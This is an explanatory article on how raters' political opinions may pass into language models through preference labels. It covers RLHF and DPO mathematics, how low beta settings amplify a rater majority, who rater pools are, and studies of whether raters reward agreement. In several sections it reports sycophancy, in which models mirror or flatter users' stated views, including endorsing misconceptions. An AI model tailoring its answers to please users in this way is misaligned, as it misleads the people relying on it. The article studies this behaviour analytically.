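# How raters' opinions pass into language models through preference labels

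## What preference labels are and how they could carry opinions

A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person picks the better one, and a preference label records the choice. Companies that build chatbots, including OpenAI and Anthropic, collect these labels and tune their models towards the kind of answer people pick. The people who choose are raters (also called annotators or labellers), and most are paid contractors. A model's rater pool is everyone whose labels went into its training.

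Raters often compare stories, summaries and code, where political opinion hardly matters, but some prompts ask for a view. If a rater then prefers the answer she agrees with, her label reflects both her opinion and her judgement of quality. A model tuned on many such labels may come to express the majority view among its raters to everyone who uses it. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) listed raters among the groups whose opinions could appear in a model, along with the internet users who wrote its training text and the people who designed it.

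### The training steps

Training begins with a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word or word fragment well. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

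The method for turning a base model into an assistant comes largely from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to build it. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, or demonstrations. Contractors wrote the demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

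The researchers then collected preference labels. For some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how much the raters would like the answer.

The last step gives the procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers to a further set of prompts, about 31,000 in this case. The reward model, rather than a human, scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model can move from the SFT model.

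Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training on each pair with this method, known as DPO, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the effect is strongest where the model currently ranks the rejected answer higher.

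Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert describes many rounds of tuning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions such as mathematics, and preference labels from other language models instead of people. The leading laboratories don't disclose the mix of human and machine labels behind their models, though he reports that they still treat human labels as a competitive advantage.

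### One pair of answers, from the screen to the model

Researchers gauge models' politics with questions like "Should the United States have stricter gun laws?" *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for instance, includes support for stricter gun control among its test topics. A developer might draw two answers to this question from its SFT model. Both go through the same arguments at the same length, but answer A favours stricter laws, citing background checks, while answer B opposes them, citing self-defence and the Second Amendment.

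A rater sees two answers side by side under the prompt, with a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Under her guidelines, answers should be helpful and accurate, and both are. She supports stricter laws herself and finds A better argued, so she clicks "A is slightly better".

The dataset now gains one entry: the prompt, answer A as chosen, and answer B as rejected. Developers commonly reduce such scales to a plain win or loss before training, so the word "slightly" usually disappears. Her reason was never recorded. A colleague who opposes gun control and picked A for its clearer prose would have produced the same entry. As Lambert stresses, "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, not good or correct.

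Training the reward model on this entry raises A's score relative to B's, but a single entry has little effect. Suppose, however, that 60% of the raters support stricter gun laws and 40% oppose them, that they all choose the answer favouring their own side when two answers are close in quality, and that the dataset contains several thousand such comparisons about guns. Answers in favour of stricter laws then win about 60% of these comparisons, and no difference in length or clarity explains it. A reward model that adds a small bonus for supporting gun control will predict these labels better than one without the bonus, and training optimizes the reward model for better prediction.

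In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes several answers to a different prompt, such as whether a city should ban handguns. The answers in favour score slightly higher, so the update makes answers like them more likely. People who later ask the original question get an answer in favour more often than they would have before. DPO instead uses the pair to update the language model directly. How far a 60% majority moves the model depends on the tuning formula and the strength of the penalty, and the model's share of answers in favour can exceed 60%.

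### The hypothesis as four links

The gun-control example took four things for granted. The hypothesis that raters' opinions pass into models needs all of them:

1. Raters favour answers that match their own beliefs.
2. The rater pool leans one way on the question.
3. The labelled pairs differ in opinion.
4. Training carries the lean into the model's default answers.

Raters might not show belief-matching, the tendency to favour an answer because it agrees with what one already believes, for several reasons. One is that they may be following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledged that the labels reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for a rater. Under "extension" she stands in for the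 designers and answers as they would, so her own view of, say, gun control should not affect her answers. Under "evidence" she reports on something outside herself, such as whether a claim is true or what her community finds offensive. Under "authority" she helps decide how the system should behave, as one member of a representative group. Belief-matching is a fault in the first role, but in the third her own view is close to what the developer is asking for. Few developers state which role they intend, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or "their innate values".

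A rater may also have no belief for a label to reflect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the context. Labels given this way carry noise or traces of the task's wording rather than a political view.

Even if raters strongly favour answers that match their beliefs, the effect cancels out when the pool divides evenly. A pool's lean varies by question, since the same forty people can split four to one on guns and evenly on taxes. The effect also depends on how the developer combines judgements. To reduce costs, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so there was no vote on those pairs and a majority could influence the labels only across the dataset as a whole. Where several raters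 judge the same pair, the developer can keep the percentage on each side or only the majority's choice, which makes a sixty–forty split look unanimous.

A rater can reward an opinion only if one answer expresses it and the other does not. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that only pairs with one answer endorsing a user's false belief and one correcting it can change how the reward model scores endorsements against corrections. The same logic applies to answers for and against gun control, but such pairs may be scarce. Both answers commonly come from the model in training or a closely related one, and if SFT has taught that model to list the arguments on each side without taking a position, neither answer will favor a side. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, call the difference in stance between chosen and rejected answers the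 "value gap". Without a gap, the rater can judge only style and quality, so the label can't carry an opinion about gun control.

The lean can still get lost in training. The reward model may instead learn to reward another feature that happens to accompany the winning opinion, such as length, in which case the language model becomes wordier but no more favourable to gun control. The penalty for straying from the SFT model may keep the language model's answers from changing much, or a later round of tuning may overwrite the change. The hypothesis also concerns default answers, which a model gives when the prompt doesn't describe the asker or say whom to imitate. Researchers usually summarise these as an opinion distribution, the probability a model gives to each possible answer, and compare it with the shares of people who choose each answer in a poll. OpinionQA, a set of US poll questions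 from Pew Research, was made for this comparison. A model could show a lean on prompts that resemble its training data but not on a poll question.

### Imprinting and user mirroring

If all four links hold, the result is imprinting, a lasting shift of the model's default answers towards the opinions common in its rater pool, whoever is asking. In user mirroring, the model adjusts its answer to the views or identity of the person asking. Researchers usually discuss mirroring as part of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the narrower term "perspective sycophancy" for excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint.

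Raters who prefer answers that match their own beliefs could make a model either sycophantic or politically slanted. Shapira and colleagues call this preference "self-agreement" and identify who writes the prompts as a factor. Suppose raters label answers to their own messages. A hunter complains about a new gun bill and picks the answer that sympathises, while a campaigner praises the bill and picks the answer that applauds. The two labels favour opposite sides of the gun debate, but both favour agreeing with the user, so the reward model could learn to score agreement highly. If other people do the labelling, a rater's politics no longer track those of the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this separation would make models less sycophantic. It would not remove a political lean that most of the raters share.

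The two outcomes differ in how the model answers when different people ask it the same question. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) vary the asker in this way. They put each question to a model with no introduction, then with an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and then with "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican". For a model whose raters mostly favoured stricter gun laws, the predictions are as follows.

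| Who asks | Imprinting alone | User mirroring alone |
|---|---|---|
| A liberal | In favour | In favour |
| A conservative | In favour | Against |
| Someone unidentified | In favour | No steady lean, unless the prompt hints at who is asking |

Both accounts predict the same answer to a liberal asker, so that case can't distinguish them. (With a conservative pool, the same would be true of a conservative asker.) An unidentified asker may not isolate the default opinion, because even a prompt without a name can suggest who is asking. A multiple-choice question in the style of a pollster may read as coming from a researcher, and a model that mirrors its users could then give the answer it associates with researchers. The conservative asker is therefore the clearest case, although a real model may well both mirror its users and have a default opinion. It might favour stricter laws in nearly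 all its answers to liberals, most of its answers to unidentified askers and half of its answers to conservatives. Its answers would then shift with the asker, but around a default that leans liberal.

### Rival sources of a model's opinions

A model that favours gun control whoever asks need not have got this from its raters. The direct check is to replace the rater pool, hold everything else fixed and see whether the default answers move. Without that check, four other sources remain in play:

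- Pretraining text: the base model may already reproduce opinions common among the people who wrote its training text, and tuning may leave them in place.
- Demonstrations: the example answers in SFT may take sides, whether a contractor or another language model wrote them.
- Developers' instructions: a company may tell its raters which answers to reward, or train the model on written principles, so that the opinion is the company's own.
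- Accommodation to the asker: what looks like a standing opinion may be the model's adjustment to the kind of person who seems to be asking.

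## Why a majority among raters can become near-unanimity in a model

In the gun-control example, answers in favour of stricter laws won 60% of the comparisons. A model tuned on those labels could take each side about as often as the raters do, but with the settings developers commonly use, the mathematics of preference training predicts that it will argue for stricter laws nearly every time.

### From choices to a reward gap

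Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, here the reward, and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 in A's favor gives it about a 73% chance.

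Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of the labels favour A, the average log-probability of the labels is

p × log P(A beats B) + (1 − p) × log P(B beats A)

This is highest when P(A beats B) equals p, and solving for the rewards gives

r(A) − r(B) = log[p / (1 − p)]

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of A in the raters' pooled choices, so the fitted reward gap is the log of those odds. For a 60/40 split, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is 0.405.

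The same gap can come from different rater pools. In one, 60% of the raters might always pick A and 40% always pick B, while in another, every rater might pick A six times in ten. Bradley–Terry suits the second pool, where raters share one set of preferences but choose inconsistently, but both pools produce the same 60/40 split in the labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label without reaching the reward model. A rater's politics are hidden context because developers pool the labels without recording who gave them.

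### From the reward gap to the tuned model

The reinforcement learning step maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is usually the SFT model. The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) is the average log-ratio between the tuned model's probability for an answer and the reference model's. Beta is a number the developer chooses, and it sets the price of moving away from the reference model. A high beta keeps the tuned model close, while a low one lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the exact solution to this problem, so both methods have the same optimum:

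tuned probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combined this solution with the Bradley–Terry fit for two answers. Written as odds, their result is

tuned odds of A = reference odds of A × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

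The tuned model's odds depend on the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. For example, a reference model might give each of two answers half the time, while raters split 60/40 and always choose the answer they believe. At β = 1, the tuned odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, as the raters do. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives that answer 98% of the time.

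According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent, 1/β, is between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999/0.0001 in the model. Even a 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

This can happen even when raters' beliefs only weakly affect their choices. Suppose belief decides only 30% of the choices and the rest are coin flips. The labels then split 53/47, because 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%. Few people inspecting the dataset would notice so small a difference, yet at β = 0.1 the tuned model gives the majority's answer about 77% of the time.

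The reference model's initial lean matters much less at low β. If 30% of its answers favour stricter laws, training on labels that favour them 60/40 raises that share to 39% at β = 1, but to 96% at β = 0.1.

| Beta | Labels 60/40, reference 50/50 | Labels 53/47, reference 50/50 | Labels 60/40, reference 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 56% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 77% | 96% |
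| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*Share of the tuned model's answers that take the rater majority's side, at the exact optimum.*

At β = 1, the formula is the same as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the raters' odds as the evidence. Setting β = 0.1 counts the same evidence ten times. That can be sensible if raters are fallible judges of a single truth, since a majority vote then removes errors. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a widely used Anthropic dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, where much of the disagreement is probably random. But on gun control, many of the 40% are reporting a different opinion, and counting the majority ten times removes that opinion from the model's answers.

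### When the prompt reveals the rater's side

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so the difference in score between two positions can vary between kinds of prompt. For each kind, the fitted difference is the log-odds that the raters who labelled those prompts prefer one position to the other. Training produces imprinting or user mirroring depending on how these odds change with the prompt writer's stance.

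Suppose first that raters label prompts written by strangers and assigned to them at random. Then 60% of the labels favour stricter laws whether the prompt's writer is a hunter or a gun-control campaigner. The reward gap is 0.405 on every prompt, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model argues for stricter laws 98% of the time to both writers, which is pure imprinting.

Now suppose raters write the prompts they label. They still choose the answers that match their beliefs, and opponents of stricter laws mention hunting twice as often as supporters do. Among prompts that mention hunting, the odds that the rater is a supporter fall from 1.5 to 0.75. The gap turns negative, and at β = 0.1 only 5% of the model's answers to those prompts favour stricter laws. When the prompt doesn't hint at the rater's view, 98% of answers still favour them.

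A weaker clue would not have reversed the answer. If opponents mentioned hunting only 1.2 times as often, the odds would be 1.25 and the model would still favour stricter laws in about 90% of its answers to hunters. Mirroring requires a clue strong enough to outweigh the lean of the pool, which for a 60/40 pool means one more than 1.5 times as common among the minority as among the majority. Otherwise the model mostly gives the majority's view to every asker, though somewhat less often to those who seem to disagree.

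Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can also cause mirroring without sharing the asker's views, if they prefer answers that feel supportive or spare the user embarrassment. They measure this bias as the average log-odds that an answer agreeing with the prompt's stance is preferred to one that does not. Under mirroring, this measure is positive for both liberal and conservative prompts, while under imprinting by a liberal pool of raters, it is positive for liberal prompts and negative for conservative ones.

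### More than two answers

With two answers, the reward model gives the higher reward to the one that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with three or more, the rewards put the answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

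The Borda winner need not be the most common first choice. Suppose 45% of raters prefer tightening gun laws to leaving them alone, and leaving them alone to loosening them, while 35% hold the reverse order. The other 20% prefer leaving the laws alone and split evenly between the other two. Leaving the laws alone beats tightening by 55% to 45% and loosening by 65% to 35%, so it averages 60%, compared with 50% for tightening and 40% for loosening.

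Leaving the laws alone therefore gets the highest reward, although only a fifth of the raters put it first. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the three positions rewards of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the reference model gives each position equal probability and β = 0.1, the tuned model recommends leaving the laws alone 93% of the time. It would look moderate in a survey, but its answers would be uniform because of the same exponent as before.

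Slocum and colleagues reach a different conclusion for questions with many possible answers because they assume the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Under that assumption, the share of people who like an answer best replaces p in the formula. In their hypothetical survey on reducing inequality, 55% favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. At β = 0.1, the tuned model would pick the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. Plackett–Luce doesn't fit opinions that run along a scale, with a middle position that many people accept as second best, so the Borda result is the better guide for these.

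Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some of the minority lose information they need to afford college. Scores on a numerical scale could in principle show that mentioning the grant has the higher average benefit. No method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone in every case, though it is possible in some, for instance when differences between raters amount to the same kind of random noise on every answer.

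Borda counts also give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wants stricter laws can help the answer that supports them by voting against its closest rival, even when she thinks the rival is better than the other answer shown. If she did this deliberately, her labels would look the same as honest ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range flags answers on which raters may disagree. They tested this on labels Anthropic had collected by asking raters to reward either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one version of the method, the features of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels, 77% on the harmlessness labels and 53% on both together. The drop revealed that the labels differed, even though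 the model had no information about which instruction applied. The same check could flag a political split in a rater pool, although it would not identify which side each rater was on.

### Penalties and training methods that keep the minority's share

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace the problem to the penalty. Even if the reward model captured the raters' preferences perfectly, the tuned model would be skewed, because the optimum depends on beta and on the reference model. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, minority preferences almost disappear from the tuned model. A low beta can cause this, and so can a lopsided reference model, because an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero under any finite reward.

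They drew random pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to look for lopsidedness. In most pairs, the reference model put nearly all the probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Length may be one reason, since every extra word lowers a text's probability. But this finding is about individual texts, and an opinion can appear in thousands of wordings, so a large gap between two texts is weak evidence of the balance between opinions.

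Xiao and colleagues then asked which penalty would make the tuned model's probabilities match the shares implied by the rewards. They derived a differential equation that any such penalty must satisfy. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, its only solution is a bonus equal to −log of the probability the model gives to its answer. Averaged over answers, this bonus is the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. The optimum becomes

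tuned probability of y = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers)

For labels split 60/40 this gives exactly 60%, whatever the reference model preferred.

The reference model also keeps the output readable. OPT-1.3B trained without it produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is, where lower is better) above 2,300, against about 7 under the usual penalty. A revised version applies the matching bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and the usual kind of penalty to the rest. It reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and by 41% on OPT-1.3B. These experiments divided the reward by beta before using it as the target, so they show a correction for the reference model's bias but don't test the amplification that a low beta causes.

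Slocum and colleagues split the standard penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for variety and one for closeness to the reference model. With a variety weight of 1 and a closeness weight of 0.1, a model trained from the 30/70 reference model on the 60/40 labels gives the majority's answer 58% of the time, instead of 96%. But in their experiments, quality declined as the variety weight rose, and the best results came from intermediate values. A developer who wanted proportional opinions would therefore probably get weaker answers on other questions, unless the setting could apply only to contested ones.

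Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, changed what the model learns from the labels rather than changing the penalty. They first tracked ordinary DPO training on artificial dialogues about global issues, in which each opinion was chosen in proportion to its share in a country's opinion polls. As training went on, the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers widened for the most common opinion, while for the least common it was negative and kept falling. They attribute this to opposing labels partly cancelling out. A correct Bradley–Terry fit would also show this pattern, because if the gap is +0.405 for labels that favour A, it must be −0.405 for labels that favour B.

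Their alternative trains the model to state a belief first, such as "very bad job" on a question about the European Union's climate policy, then write an answer that expresses it. One part of the training matches how often the model states each belief to the group's poll results. The other applies DPO to answers once the belief is fixed, so labels from opposing camps no longer compete. On questions with US poll data, they measured the distance between the model's opinion distribution and the poll's, where 0 means identical. For Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, the distance was 0.12 after SFT, 0.35 after DPO and 0.07 with the new method. The method requires a separate model for each group, and its training data must include a belief with every label. Ordinary preference datasets record no beliefs, so a developer would have to infer them from the text.

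### Where real training departs from the formula

The 98% figure is the exact optimum for a model that can represent any distribution of answers. Developers often stop training before a model reaches it, and Xiao and colleagues believe OpenAI has done so deliberately to limit this kind of bias. A model stopped early might have moved only from 50% to 70%, for example. Stopping early doesn't change the optimum, so more training on the same labels should move the model closer to 98%.

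The reward gap may not equal the raters' log-odds either. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models trained on identical preference data favoured different values depending on their base model. Dividing the gap by β enlarges such errors along with the raters' lean. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the gap changes the tuned model's odds by a factor of about 7, and an error of 0.5 can make the minority's answer the more likely one.

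The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. If cautious training left the fitted gap at 0.04 instead of 0.405, β = 0.1 would bring the model back to about 60%. Xiao and colleagues accept that β may correct for a badly scaled reward model in this way. We can therefore infer little about amplification from β unless the rewards are in log-odds units.

Each side of an issue covers many possible answers, and the model's opinion is the total probability on each side. Shapira and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the average of exp(r/β) over a side's answers, which a few very high scores can dominate. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.7 higher than another counts about 1,100 times as much. One exceptionally well-written case against stricter laws could therefore outweigh many ordinary ones in favour, even if the answers in favour have a higher average reward.

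Instead of using beta, some systems draw several answers and return the one with the highest reward. If every answer in favour of stricter laws scores above every answer against, the best of four draws from an evenly split model will be in favour 94% of the time, whatever the size of the gap in reward.

Some evidence from trained models fits the prediction. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured amplification under several training methods, and Santurkar and colleagues found near-certain survey answers in OpenAI's text-davinci-003. But Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets usually take nearly the same stance. So the reward gap on gun control may come mostly from the reward model's base model or from style, and a low beta would amplify that gap as readily as one that came from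 the raters.

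## Studies of raters: who they are and whether they reward agreement

Preference labels can carry a political lean only if the rater pool leans one way and raters favour answers they agree with. Developers have published some figures on who their raters are, and researchers have searched the labels for signs that raters reward agreement. Combining this evidence is hard because the developers' surveys left out politics and most preference datasets don't record what raters believe.

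### Known rater pools

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Most of the respondents were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans.

As part of choosing these contractors, the researchers had candidates flag sensitive text, including political material, and rank answers by quality. Candidates needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers on both tests. Someone who disagreed with them about which political text was sensitive was therefore less likely to be hired. This may have narrowed the range of opinion in the pool in ways that a survey of age and nationality can't show.

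The researchers also checked whether the labels depended on who gave them. They divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on labels from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so most of what they learned was common to all the groups. But only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts were requests for opinionated content, so even a sharp political divide between the groups would barely have changed the overall accuracy.

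*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a pool that relied on fewer people. Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later added others from Upwork. At one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers on the sophistication and variety of their writing and kept the best as "select" workers. With those from Upwork, this group numbered about 30. The researchers did not filter workers for agreement with their own judgments, and agreement was low, at about 63%.

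A pool this small can lean by chance. Suppose a developer draws 20 raters at random from a population that is evenly divided on gun control. About half the time, at least 12 of them will be on the same side, as in the earlier 60/40 example. With 40 raters, the chance of a split at least that uneven is still about 27%. Unequal workloads make a lean more likely, because a few prolific raters can outweigh the rest.

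Other developers' figures from the same period show some similar skews. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that 66% of the 324 US crowdworkers Anthropic paid to provoke its models into bad behaviour had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in census data. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the crowdworkers for Google's chatbot LaMDA, according to *LaMDA* (2022). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's earlier raters, who compared summaries, were disproportionately White and American.

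Academic researchers have assembled a much broader pool of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, an online research panel. Their UK and US samples were meant to match the census, and they ran separate studies in 33 other countries. The participants were born in 75 countries but were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

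Each participant held up to six conversations, two of them about something controversial in their own community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. A code links each score to the participant's profile, whereas OpenAI's anonymous survey can't be matched to anyone's labels.

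| Pool | Raters | What the surveys found | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | About 40 | Of 19 respondents, 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; 74% under 35; 89% with a degree | Customers (80%) and contractors (20%) |
| Anthropic's select workers | About 30 | Of 28 respondents, 68% White; 82% aged 25 to 44; 71% with a degree | The raters |
| PRISM participants | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries; disproportionately White, Western and educated | The raters |

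*None of the three sets of demographic questions covered political views.*

The InstructGPT figures remained the main public source on OpenAI's raters for some time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) still relied on them because OpenAI had disclosed few details since. By January 2024, ChatGPT users in 193 countries could also rate its answers, which widened the range of people giving feedback. But these users choose whether to rate answers, and their country is a poor guide to which side of a political question they favour.

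### Evidence that raters reward agreement

The best-known evidence of belief-matching comes from the labels of Anthropic's crowdworkers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset containing these labels. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the beliefs the user had stated or implied. The researchers coded each comparison as +1, −1 or 0 and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised the odds of the rater choosing an answer when the other features were equal.

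The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs left out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature moved an answer's chance of being chosen more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an assertive tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

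The user and the rater in this dataset were the same person. Bai and colleagues had each worker write messages to the model and pick the better of two replies, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs matched views the rater had expressed. The result is therefore evidence that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, although workers were paid to write the conversations and the views in their messages may not have been their own. The regression also can't show whether raters favour answers that match opinions they haven't mentioned, which they would have to do for their opinions to slant the label on a stranger's neutral question about gun laws.

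If a rater favors answers on her own side to the same extent, the effect on any one label is slight. Suppose every rater picks the answer on her own side 56% of the time, the most any feature in the regression would allow. A pool of raters split 60/40 on gun control would then produce labels split 51.2 to 48.8. If the reference model is evenly divided, the tuned model would take the majority's side in about 62% of its answers at β = 0.1 and about 99% at β = 0.01.

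In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for the same preference in HH-RLHF, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, and in Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four answers. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with claims in the user's prompt, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

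| Dataset | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Unlike the regression, these figures don't control for other differences between the answers, such as truthfulness.

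Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation, because raters often preferred agreement where the user was right. But the preference for agreement was stronger than average in all three datasets on contested moral claims, the category closest to political opinions. The researchers attribute part of the difference between datasets to the task. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may vote for what they like, whereas Community Alignment's raters may have treated the task as a question about values. In Community Alignment, the two responses were also equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, which left raters fewer chances to reward agreement.

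Raters can also prefer answers that agree with the user for reasons unrelated to their own beliefs. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers who had not written the prompts compared an answer that corrected the misconception with one that endorsed it persuasively. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. A rater who chose the false answer may have found it convincing or may already have held the misconception. Only the second would be belief-matching, and distinguishing the two cases requires asking raters what they believed beforehand.

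Raters don't generally say they look for agreement. When Kirk and colleagues asked the PRISM participants how important various qualities were in a model, factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with the participants' own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on either side. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular answers, so they are poor evidence of what participants rewarded.

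The PRISM scores also suggest that raters dislike neutrality expressed as a disclaimer. Answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower than others, and outright refusals scored lower still. Training on such scores would push a model to engage with contested questions, but would not by itself determine which side the model took.

### When researchers know the rater's own views

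A more direct test is to record people's politics and then observe what they choose. In the experiments described in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot to fact-check headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, as did three-quarters of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

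These differences are far larger than any in the preference labels, but choosing a chatbot by its politics isn't the same as judging two answers for quality. Still, the figures show that a pool with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives might not produce evenly divided labels. If the remaining conservatives all chose the left-leaning chatbot, such a pool would favour it by 62% to 38%. The pool's lean on a question therefore depends on both how many people are on each side and how strongly each side favours its own answers.

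*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people's beliefs and had them rate the toxicity of social media posts. Conservatives and people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Beliefs can thus affect a judgement that looks like applying a definition. Developers ask for similar judgements when they have raters decide which of two answers is less harmful. But the participants rated single posts by other people, and the study did not test whether they would favour a chatbot's answer because it agreed with them.

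### Labels without a settled opinion behind them

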